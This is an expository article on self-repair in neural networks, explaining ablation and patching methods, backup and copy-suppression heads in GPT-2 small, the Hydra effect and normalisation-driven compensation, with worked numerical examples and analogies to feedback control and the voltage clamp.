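# Self-repair and internal diagnostics in neural networks and adaptive AI systems

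## Perturbation, recovery and feedback in neural networks

In neural network research, self-repair means that a network partly or fully regains a function after something disturbs its internal computation. The term is most common in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in that field disable part of a network to learn what that part does, and sometimes find that the output barely changes. Researchers who study self-organising systems and robots also use the term for patterns that grow back and machines that regain a lost ability.

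GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this answer to three attention heads, small parts of the model that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, as other heads began to supply that name.

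Researchers disagree about whether a neural network's recovery from a disturbance counts as repair. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about terminology, because a network can keep working after a disturbance in several different ways.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same from one sentence to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular sentence. Switching off an attention head while the model processes a sentence changes the activations for that sentence but not the weights.

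Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token and its position. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, stripped to words, one layer does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads. A head moves information between positions. It computes how strongly the current token should draw on each earlier token, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries of the vector between the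 two matrices are the MLP's neurons.

Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a component receives it. In one common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. The scaling of each component's output therefore depends on the outputs of the others. If removing one attention head shortens the vector, the model divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining contributions larger.

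After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by a final matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A larger logit means a higher probability, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

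Because the final stream is a sum, a researcher who holds the normalisation factor fixed can split a logit into the amounts that each component adds by itself, called its direct effect. Within a single pass through the network, information runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so if a head in layer 9 is removed, self-repair can only come from components downstream of it, such as those in layer 10.

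### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation can strike in different places, and each leaves something different intact for a recovery to draw on.

| Place | Example | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Someone deletes or misspells words in the prompt | The whole network |
| Activation | An experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer | The input and all the weights |
| Component | An experimenter replaces a head's output with zeros | The other components |
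| Weight | An engineer rounds the weights to fewer digits to save memory | The input and the wiring |
| Body | A robot loses a leg | The network that controls it |

Internal perturbations are changes to a network's activations, components or weights. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its value with zero, an average, or the value it takes on some other input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) treats recovery from a damaged input as related to, but distinct from, recovery from ablation. The distinction is sound because a damaged prompt leaves intact every component that might do the correcting, while ablation may remove one of them.

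Perturbations also differ in how long they last. Some affect a single step, such as a change to the activations at one token. Others are sustained, as when the experimenter adds the same vector at every token while the model writes. Permanent ones include a change to the stored weights or a robot's broken limb. After a one-step disturbance, a system may return to the state it would otherwise have been in. Under a sustained one, it has to keep counteracting the disturbance, and after a permanent loss it can recover the function only by other means. These categories overlap somewhat in language models, because a model keeps the activations of earlier tokens and also reads the words it has already written. A disturbance at one token can therefore affect the output long after the experimenter has stopped.

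### Measuring recovery

Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *A New Kind of Network?*, score recovery with a formula that suits any system whose performance can be put in numbers:

recovery = (final − damaged) / (before − damaged)

Suppose a system scores 90 before the damage, 40 just after it, and 80 at the end. It has regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, so recovery is 80%. A system that stays at 40 scores 0%, and one that falls further to 30 scores −20%. One that finishes at 95 has overshot its original score and scores 110%. The formula also works for measures where lower is better, such as an error rate, because both differences change sign.

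The recovery percentage is only as reliable as the three numbers used to calculate it. The final number must be measured at a stated time, since the same system may have recovered 20% after one step and 80% after a hundred. When the damage is small, small fluctuations can change the percentage greatly. If a score falls from 90 to 89 and then rises to 90.5, the formula gives a recovery of 150%, most of which could be noise. The percentage also does not show how a system recovered. Spitznagel and Keuper tested networks that regrow a damaged picture over hundreds of updates, alongside ordinary image networks that produce the picture in a single step. The single-step networks scored 100% after damage, although they had no updates in which to regrow anything.

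Recovery is harder to measure in transformers. Later layers respond to a head's removal within the same forward pass, so the output never shows the "damaged" score or a climb back from it. Researchers have to calculate that score by working out what the logit would have been if every later component had behaved as before. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a small example. A head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit, so removing it should lower the logit by about 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. They count the missing 0.3 as self-repair, which is a recovery of 60% in the formula above. On real text, they found that self-repair varied widely from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

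### Robustness and the four senses of self-repair

Robustness means that the function never drops in the first place. *Thought Anchors* (2025) gives an example from a reasoning model with 1,920 attention heads that answered 64.1% of a set of problems correctly. Removing 128 heads did not significantly change accuracy. Removing 512 control heads reduced it to 37%, and removing 512 heads identified as important for reasoning reduced it to 28%.

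Accuracy alone doesn't show why the first 128 heads were dispensable. They may have been doing nothing useful on those problems, other heads may have been doing the same work all along, or other heads may have changed what they did after the removal. The same ambiguity arises in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), where removing five induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured benefit, depending on the model. The paper describes the smallest losses, in the larger models, as extreme compensation, but a small loss on its own is equally consistent with redundancy.

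The word self-repair, for its part, covers four processes.

**Compensation** is a change in other components that offsets part of the loss an ablation causes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) use this narrow sense in *Copy Suppression*, and it is the usual one in interpretability. To show compensation, a researcher has to compare the network's internal components before and after the ablation. McGrath and colleagues did so in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the cases they illustrate, after they ablated one attention layer, a later one, layer 20, contributed much more to the answer than it had in the intact model. The definition leaves open whether the later layer responds to damage in any interesting sense. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that it does not, and that the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the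 removed one before the ablation.

**Passive error correction** happens when a network's ordinary computation moves a disturbed state back towards what it would have been, without a separate step to detect the fault. Garg and Beck trained small transformers on clean number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers overwritten. The models often still gave the right continuation, and accuracy was around 50% even with 40% of the positions corrupted. When a model was right, its internal state at the final position pointed in nearly the same direction as it did on the clean sequence. Some of this must be due to redundancy in the input, since a sequence that rises by two at every step repeats its rule many times, but the similarity of the internal states is evidence that the models also corrected the disturbance.

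**Correction during generation** takes place over many tokens. For example, a model may write that 17 times 6 is 112, then correct the answer to 102 a line later. The function visibly fails before it recovers, so the recovery formula applies without a constructed baseline. The cause of the correction is harder to establish. The model may have detected a disturbance in its own activations, or it may have only read the wrong answer in its output, as it would read an error in anyone else's text.

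**Rebuilding** restores a lost function either by learning, which changes the weights, or by regrowth, which restores a state. The clearest example of regrowth is the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all run the same small network and receive information only from their neighbours. Spitznagel and Keuper let such grids grow a picture, then set a circular patch of cells to zero. The best design regained 98.32% of the lost quality, while one with a narrower view of the neighbourhood regained 58.74%. Regrowth was reliable only when training had reused the grids' own earlier states, some of them with damage added; otherwise the picture drifted or collapsed. The network that each cell runs was never damaged, so this was a much easier test than losing that network would be.

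### Feedback loops and monitors

A thermostat illustrates a deliberate repair mechanism. Someone chooses a set point, say 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a comparator finds the difference between that and the set point, and an actuator, the heater, works to reduce the difference. If an open window cools the room to 17 degrees, the heater runs until the three-degree gap closes. The warmer air reaches the sensor, which switches the heater off, so the arrangement forms a loop. Engineers call this negative feedback because the heater's action opposes the change in temperature. Biologists describe the body's regulation with the same parts. *Homeostatic medicine* lists a controlled variable, a sensor, a comparator and an effector, and uses blood pressure as its example.

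The parts of a feedback loop need not be separate objects. *Homeostasis* (Billman, 2020) describes a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in the third century BC. When the water in its reservoir fell, a float fell with it and opened a valve, and the incoming water lifted the float until the valve shut. The float both sensed the water level and compared it with the set point, which was the height at which the valve closed. A feedback loop inside a neural network is also more likely to combine these functions than to have a separate, labelled part for each.

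A monitor measures and reports on a computation without changing it. A thermometer with an alarm is a monitor, and if a person responds to the alarm by turning up the heating, the person completes the feedback loop. Garg and Beck built a monitor for language models, a simple classifier that uses the activations after the first block to predict whether the model will fail on a corrupted prompt. Given one prompt that leads to failure and one that does not, it ranks the failing one as riskier about 78% of the time. The classifier is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it does not repair the failures.

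Other systems return to a value, or act to reach one, without feedback. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl without sensing its position or comparing it with a target. A boiler on a timer heats the house for an hour whether or not the house is cold. An observer with a single recording of a temperature that dips and returns can't always tell whether feedback restored it. The observer can find out by cutting the link between measurement and action and seeing whether the recovery stops.

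In a single forward pass of a transformer, no information returns to an earlier layer. A late layer can offset the effect of an early one, but it cannot act on the early layer and then measure the result. Feedback requires the later state to re-enter the network through generated tokens, a recurrent connection or external equipment.

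## Clamping an internal state to find out what it does

A feedback loop can also be used to take measurements. In the 1940s physiologists wanted to know which electrical currents make a nerve fibre fire, but this was hard to find out because voltage and current in a nerve affect each other. When the inside of the fibre becomes slightly more positive, the membrane lets in sodium ions, whose positive charge raises the voltage further, and the membrane then lets in more. Brown (2022) explains in *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* that once the voltage has risen 12 to 15 millivolts above rest, the fibre always fires a full-sized impulse, however strong or weak the stimulus was. An observer therefore can't tell from the impulse how much current flows at any one voltage.

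The voltage clamp stops the membrane voltage from running away. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz (1952), in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon*, pushed two silver wires, each 20 micrometres thick, down the inside of a squid's giant nerve fibre. One wire recorded the voltage across the membrane. An amplifier compared this voltage with the experimenters' target and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. The voltage stayed within 1–2% of the target. If sodium carried charge in, the amplifier had to supply an equal and opposite current, so its output measured the current crossing the membrane.

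The equation they started from shows why fixing one variable makes another readable:

total current = capacitance × rate of change of voltage + ionic current

The membrane stores charge, and the first term is the current that changes the amount stored. When the voltage is constant, the stored charge doesn't change, so this term is zero and only the current that ions carry through the membrane remains. Brown adds that the wire short-circuited the fibre lengthwise, which also removed the current flowing along it. The experimenters could then step the voltage from one level to the next and record how the ionic current developed at each. When they replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater, the early inward current disappeared, which showed that sodium carried it.

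George Marmont built the amplifier for the voltage clamp while working with Kenneth Cole, who published the first recordings in 1949. Hodgkin and Huxley often get credit for inventing the clamp, but Hodgkin saw the apparatus in Chicago in 1948 and added a second wire because Cole's single wire distorted the larger currents.

A clamped fibre is artificial because its voltage is the same along the whole clamped length, whereas the voltage of a real impulse varies with place and time as it travels. Hodgkin and colleagues answered this concern at the end of the series of papers they began in 1952, by using the clamped measurements to calculate the shape and speed of the impulse in an unclamped fibre. Predicting unclamped behaviour from clamped behaviour is a good test for any clamp, including those that researchers use on neural networks.

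### The clamps used on networks

To clamp part of a network, the experimenter's program overwrites an activation with a chosen number, and the later layers compute from that number as they would from any other. Unlike a voltage clamp on a neuron, this needs no amplifier and produces no holding current to measure, so the experimenter measures the output or the activations of later components instead. McGrath and colleagues point out that the experimenter has advantages a physiologist lacks, such as knowing every connection exactly and reading every variable at once. The main difficulty is choosing what value to give the clamped activation.

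| Clamp | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What does the output lose if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many inputs | What does it lose if the component stops varying with the input? |
| Resample ablation, or noising | The component's value on another input | Does the behaviour need the component's normal value? |
| Denoising | The component's normal value, inserted into a run on a corrupted input | Is that value enough to bring the behaviour back? |
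| Feature clamp | Zero or an average, for one feature within an activation | What does this feature contribute? |
| Freezing | Later components' values from the intact run | How much of the change reaches the output without any reaction? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the input, and notes that zero ablation removes both while mean ablation leaves the constant part in place. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every input may therefore look essential under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that zero is not inherently a neutral choice. One alternative it lists is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

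*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes two directions of patching, noising and denoising. In the example of Mary and John, the clean input is the original sentence and the corrupted input is the same sentence with unrelated names. Noising copies a head's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, which shows whether the model can still answer "Mary" without that head's normal contribution. Denoising copies the head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, which shows whether that contribution alone can restore "Mary".

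Clamping a feature is a finer intervention than clamping a head or a layer. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and often find that they match recognisable concepts. Because the approximation is never perfect, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) sets the chosen feature to zero or to its average, then adds the approximation error back unchanged. Otherwise the intervention would also delete whatever the autoencoder failed to capture.

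Clamps can also apply to a single connection. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares ablating a set of heads completely with removing their output only from the input to certain later heads. The backup heads it examined became more active after the full ablation but barely changed after the narrower cut. Their response therefore depended on changes elsewhere in the computation, which an output score alone would not have shown.

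Steering differs from all of these because it adds to a value instead of holding it constant. Suppose a unit takes the value 3 on one input and 5 on another. Clamping it to 4 gives 4 both times and cuts it off from its inputs. Steering it by +1 gives 4 and 6, so the unit still carries the same information. This matters for repair because a network with feedback could offset a steering vector by lowering its own contribution at the same place, but it could not offset a clamp there, since the program overwrites whatever the network computes.

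Steering can fail even in a model where ablation and patching succeed. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that predicts missing values in tables. Ablation and patching both identified particular heads, but a steering direction computed on one set of examples brought almost no improvement on another. The researchers suggest that this model has no fixed direction for a task because it works out the task anew from each table.

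### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

Two clamping experiments, run side by side, give the standard measure of self-repair. In the first, the experimenter ablates a component and lets everything after it react. The resulting change in the output is the total effect of the ablation. In the second, the experimenter makes the same ablation but freezes all later components at the values they had in the intact run. The output now changes only through the component's own contribution, which gives the change in its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the gap between the two:

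self-repair = change in output − change in direct effect

A network with two units shows how this works. On some input, a primary unit produces p = 3. A backup unit reads p and produces

b = 0.8 × max(0, 3 − p)

and the output is p + b. In words, the backup makes up 80% of any shortfall below 3 and otherwise stays at zero. In the intact network, p is 3, b is 0 and the output is 3.

| Experiment | p | b | Output | Change |
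|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 3 | 0 | 3 | none |
| Clamp p to 0, let b react | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Clamp p to 0, freeze b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Clamp b to 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Clamp p to 2, let b react | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Patch b = 2.4 into the intact network | 3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | +2.4 |

Removing the primary unit lowers the output by 0.6, although that unit supplied the entire output. Its direct effect falls by 3, so self-repair is −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4, or 80% of the lost direct effect.

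Removing one unit at a time and watching the output badly underestimates the units' combined effect. The network loses 3 when both the primary unit and its backup are removed, but removing each alone gives scores of 0.6 for the primary and 0 for the backup, which suggests a combined loss of only 0.6.

Three other experiments do expose the backup. The first is to clamp p and read b directly; b jumps from 0 to 2.4. The second is to freeze b while clamping p, which makes the output fall by 3 instead of 0.6. In a large network, however, this shows only that something downstream compensated, not which component did. The third is to remove p first and then test the other units one at a time. Removing the backup then lowers the output by 2.4. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) builds a search method on this third approach.

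In the toy network, freezing the backup at its intact value is the same as removing it, because that value is zero. Real backup components usually contribute a little in the intact model, so freezing them and removing them give different results.

Clamping p to 2 lowers the output by only 0.2 because the backup has a smaller gap to fill, so Ahmad and colleagues treat the size of the replacement as a dose. The backup does not compensate when p is clamped above 3, and clamping p to 5 raises the output to 5. The network's behavior at one replacement value is therefore a poor guide to its behavior at others.

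Even in a clean experiment, the formula can give the same result for self-repair and for simple cancellation. McGrath and colleagues describe two small circuits whose output stays the same when a unit x is set to zero. In one, a second unit supplies whatever x has lost. In the other, the second unit always outputs −x, so the circuit's output is zero with or without the ablation. If x starts at 3, the ablation removes a direct effect of 3 in both circuits and leaves the output unchanged, so the formula gives a self-repair of 3 for both, although only the first had a working function to restore. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to look at the second unit in the intact network.

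The result can also be negative. If removing a helpful head lowers the output by more than the head's direct effect, later components do worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and distinguish it from self-repair.

### Clamping the wrong thing, or to the wrong value

Some errors are coding mistakes. The outputs of a layer's attention heads pass through a matrix that mixes them, so zeroing one slice of the result removes a bit of every head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares this common shortcut with a correct ablation on a copying task. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their top five heads had none in common. Even the correct version needs controls, such as ablating random heads and other heads in the same layer. Five heads passed that test on fresh data, but the evidence that they served the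 copying task in particular was shaky.

A more basic worry is that the clamp may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. The last row of the toy table is an example, since no input produces p = 3 and b = 2.4 together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such states for nearly any shape of natural data. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

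Moving an internal state outside its natural range is harmless if the displacement doesn't affect the next layer, because the rest of the computation stays the same. But it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units, in which a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive on every natural input. They take the two kinds of class B input, which both score zero, and add the average difference between the two classes, which this report calls steering. The score rises to 0.5 for one kind and 0.25 for the other. Both answers change to A, as expected if the added vector captured how the network recognises that class. Yet all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, which plays no part in recognising real members of class A.

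Grant and colleagues also test a partial remedy, a training penalty that draws the altered states towards averages of natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. They warn that this lowers the risk of activating a silent pathway but does not remove it.

The choice of replacement can create some of the self-repair that the experiment is meant to measure. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and looked at the tokens where the head had mattered most. The model's final normalisation factor shrank, which amplified the remaining contributions, on about 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's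 logit even though the head had been helping.

The choice of replacement value also affects how components are ranked. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that several methods that are good at finding important components under patching do much worse when the test sets components to zero. A conclusion is more trustworthy if it holds when the replacement value changes. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its main test with different kinds of ablation on a 32-billion-parameter model. Under mean ablation, removing the neurons most important for one domain lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in that domain and 0.6 points elsewhere. In the domain with the weakest contrast, the drops were 1.8 and 0.6 points, so the separation remained but was much smaller.

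### Interactions between components

The toy network's backup unit has no effect while the primary unit works and an effect of 2.4 once the primary is gone. Because its effect depends on the state of the primary, neither number is its "real" importance. Large models behave the same way. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the task with the two names, patching in both directions. Restoring only head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name, in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.294. The head ranked first of all the heads by one measure and twelfth by the other.

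They trace the discrepancy to interaction between the head and everything that reaches the output by other routes. The interaction vanishes if the later layers only add up their inputs, and it is small when the clean and corrupted activations are close. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, but on the names task in the larger GPT-2 medium the correlation was 0.15.

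Choosing very similar prompts can hide components that matter, however. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped only the names, noising no longer ranked any of the four induction heads among the 26 most important, even though all four belong to the known circuit for the task. These heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, so a comparison that suppresses the interaction also hides them.

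Scores for single heads are not additive either. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already gone, because by then those heads pushed the output towards the wrong name.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that clamping one site at a time may be unable to detect such interactions at all. Their argument is easy to follow in the toy network. Clamping p lets b recompute, so b always equals 0.8 × max(0, 3 − p). Clamping b leaves p at 3. Now take a rival theory of the output, which adds an extra term to p + b:

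0.1 × (p − 3) × (b − 0.8 × max(0, 3 − p))

The second bracket is zero when the experimenter clamps only p, and the first is zero when the experimenter clamps only b. The rival formula therefore gives the same output as the true one in every experiment that clamps a single unit, whatever the value. Only an experiment that clamps both units can distinguish the two formulas. With both clamped to zero, the rival gives an output of 0.72, but the true output is 0.

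In the 185 runs on trained networks that Kadu and colleagues analysed, single clamps always detected this kind of interaction, but only weakly. In 171 of the runs, clamping both sites together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square. In a direct test on the names circuit, changing an upstream head altered the effect of a name-copying head by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, so the effect measured for that head alone would have remained fairly accurate. This test covered one connection in one small model, and Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

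### Necessity and sufficiency

An ablation tests whether the behaviour needs a component, denoising tests whether restoring the component is enough, and the two can give opposite answers. If both units of the toy network are clamped to zero, releasing only the primary unit restores the full output of 3, and releasing only the backup restores 2.4. Either unit is enough for most of the output, yet removing either one from the intact network lowers the output by 0.6 at most. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for an idealised model. If two or more components each carry enough information to decide the answer, patching any one of them can flip the decision, but removing any one of them changes nothing. An experimenter who had only the ablation results would conclude that all of these components are dispensable.

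Gupta and colleagues found a milder mismatch in the table-predicting transformer. On a task that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, ablating one of the heads did the most harm in the first layer, but restoring the same head to a corrupted run helped most six layers later. Both experiments are valid, but they answer different questions, and a researcher who ran only one would name the wrong layer for the other.

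The best layer to edit for a repair may be different again. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites a finding by Hase and colleagues about facts stored in language models. Researchers can locate a fact by restoring activations until the model gives the right answer again, but the layer they find does not predict which layer is best to edit to change the fact.

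## How transformers compensate when a component is removed

Interpretability researchers first documented compensation in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Predicting the next word takes three steps: listing the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced these steps to 26 attention heads. Some heads act at the second "John" and detect that the name is repeated. Others carry that signal to the last word of the prompt, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John".

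Three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then produce the answer. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.) On average they place 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked that this copying works for names in general by passing the internal representation of a single name through each head's weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, which the researchers called negative name movers, also attend to the name but lower its logit.

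### The backup heads

The model still gave the right name after Wang and colleagues removed its three name movers, so they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer. Several heads that had contributed little before now contributed a large part of that effect, and the researchers named eight of them backup name movers.

This list is looser than its name suggests. The researchers included every head that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Only four of the eight heads behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John". Later researchers have used the eight as ground truth, so the same doubts apply to any score measured against them.

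*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, shows more precisely where the repair comes from. The researchers set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and measured the margin, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It fell by only 0.28 (11%), from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop was 5% in the original work, which used more varied prompts and replaced the heads' outputs with averages instead of zeros. The researchers also split the margin into the direct contributions of different heads. The "everything else" row below is what remains after subtracting those contributions.

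| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

If nothing else had changed, removing the name movers would have caused a drop of 2.52, their whole direct effect. The actual drop was 0.28, so the rest of the network made up about 89% of the loss. The backup heads supplied roughly half of that by tripling their contribution. The rest came from heads that are not on the list, whose combined effect on the right name changed from negative to positive.

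Removing only the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30, about as much as removing the name movers. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects (0.67). About half of the original margin remains even then, so the model does not depend solely on these eleven heads to produce the answer.

The backups respond gradually rather than switching on at a threshold. Turning the name movers down in four equal steps raised the size of the backups' output to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and finally 1.15 times its original value. This rise helps preserve the margin. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at the values they had in the intact model reduced the margin by a further 0.57.

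### Copy suppression

Much of the repair that doesn't come from the listed backup heads probably comes from the two negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* explains what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

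By layer 10, the residual stream at "and" already points partly in the direction that raises the logit of "love". The head computes its query from that stream, and the query matches the earlier position of "love", so the head attends there and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love". When the model predicts a repeated word more strongly, that word gets more attention and the head suppresses it more.

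The researchers tested both parts of this mechanism in the head's weights. For 95.72% of the tokens in the vocabulary, a prediction of the token drew more attention to that token than to any other. For 84.70%, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits fell most. They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, ran the model on web text, and found that 76.9% of the head's effect on the predictions remained. The suppression is useful, since the model was slightly overconfident with the head intact and became underconfident when the head's direct effect was removed.

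The same mechanism produces self-repair on the names task. In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so the two heads' queries match that position less well and the heads suppress the name less. This restores part of the lost logit, although neither head has taken on a new function such as copying names.

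The researchers removed the name movers and measured how much each later component's direct contribution rose, as a share of the total rise. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%, so most of the repair needs another explanation. This result is for one task in one small model.

Backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers predict it, whereas negative heads attend more. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to. It is only partly clear what in the name movers' signal the backup heads respond to. The signal includes the direction that stands for "Mary" in the output, but deleting that direction made little difference to most backup heads, so they must depend mainly on something else that the name movers write.

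Suppression heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is removed, the model's overconfident top prediction stays in the residual stream, and head 11.10 suppresses it more than usual.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for compensation in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, on a different kind of task. Each of their 1,209 prompts called for a fact, such as "baseball" after "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one layer's attention or MLP output at a time by replacing it with values from 15 other prompts, and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the removal.

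The researchers expected removing a layer to do at least as much harm as losing its direct effect, since removal might also disrupt later layers that relied on it. For most layers, it did less. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They acknowledge that the name is inexact, because sometimes only one head grows in importance and the output still gets worse on average.

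Two changes partly compensated for the removed layer. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. Later MLP layers, which in the intact model lower the logit of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less. Attention accounted for more of the compensation when the researchers removed an early layer, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from the MLPs. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

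The result also showed that compensation doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that dropout caused compensation, since a network trained this way benefits from backup components. But McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout and compensated anyway. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in other models.

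A language model in normal use never loses a layer, so parameters that guard against such a loss seem wasteful. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that they arise because training itself sometimes breaks a component, which favors networks that can cope. Copy suppression may explain at least some of the effect more simply. The heads that suppress less after damage are already useful in an undamaged model, where they correct overconfident predictions.

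### Single heads on ordinary text

Both lines of work used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda tested whether models also compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text. They removed heads one at a time from several families of models, using up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of text that some of the models had been trained on. Most heads have a noticeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

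Rushing and Nanda found compensation in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was usually partial and too erratic to fit a rule such as "later layers restore 70%". For one head in Pythia-410M, a small open model, the size of the head's direct effect barely predicted how far the logit fell when they removed it. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues have since disputed this, partly because seven of the ten heads their method could reach in the names circuit were counterweights.

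Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed some repair, which is hard to explain by later components taking over. In that model, the attention and MLP of each layer run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a last-layer head. The normalisation must therefore produce some repair on its own.

Normalisation can offset part of the effect of removing a head. Suppose the final residual stream has two entries, (8, 6), so its length is 10. Let the correct token's logit be ten times the first entry divided by the length, which gives 8. A head in the last layer contributes 3.5 to the first entry, so its direct effect on the logit is also 3.5. Setting the head's output to zero leaves (4.5, 6), which has a length of 7.5. The logit would be 4.5 if the model still divided by 10, but it now divides by 7.5, so the logit is 6. The logit falls by 2 instead of 3.5, and normalisation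 has "repaired" the other 1.5.

Rushing and Nanda give the general formula, where S is the scaling factor before the removal and S′ is the factor after it:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In the example, S/S′ is 10/7.5, or 4/3. The first term, which is the source of the repair, is 1/3 × 8 = 2.67. The second is 4/3 × (−3.5) = −4.67, and the two add up to −2.

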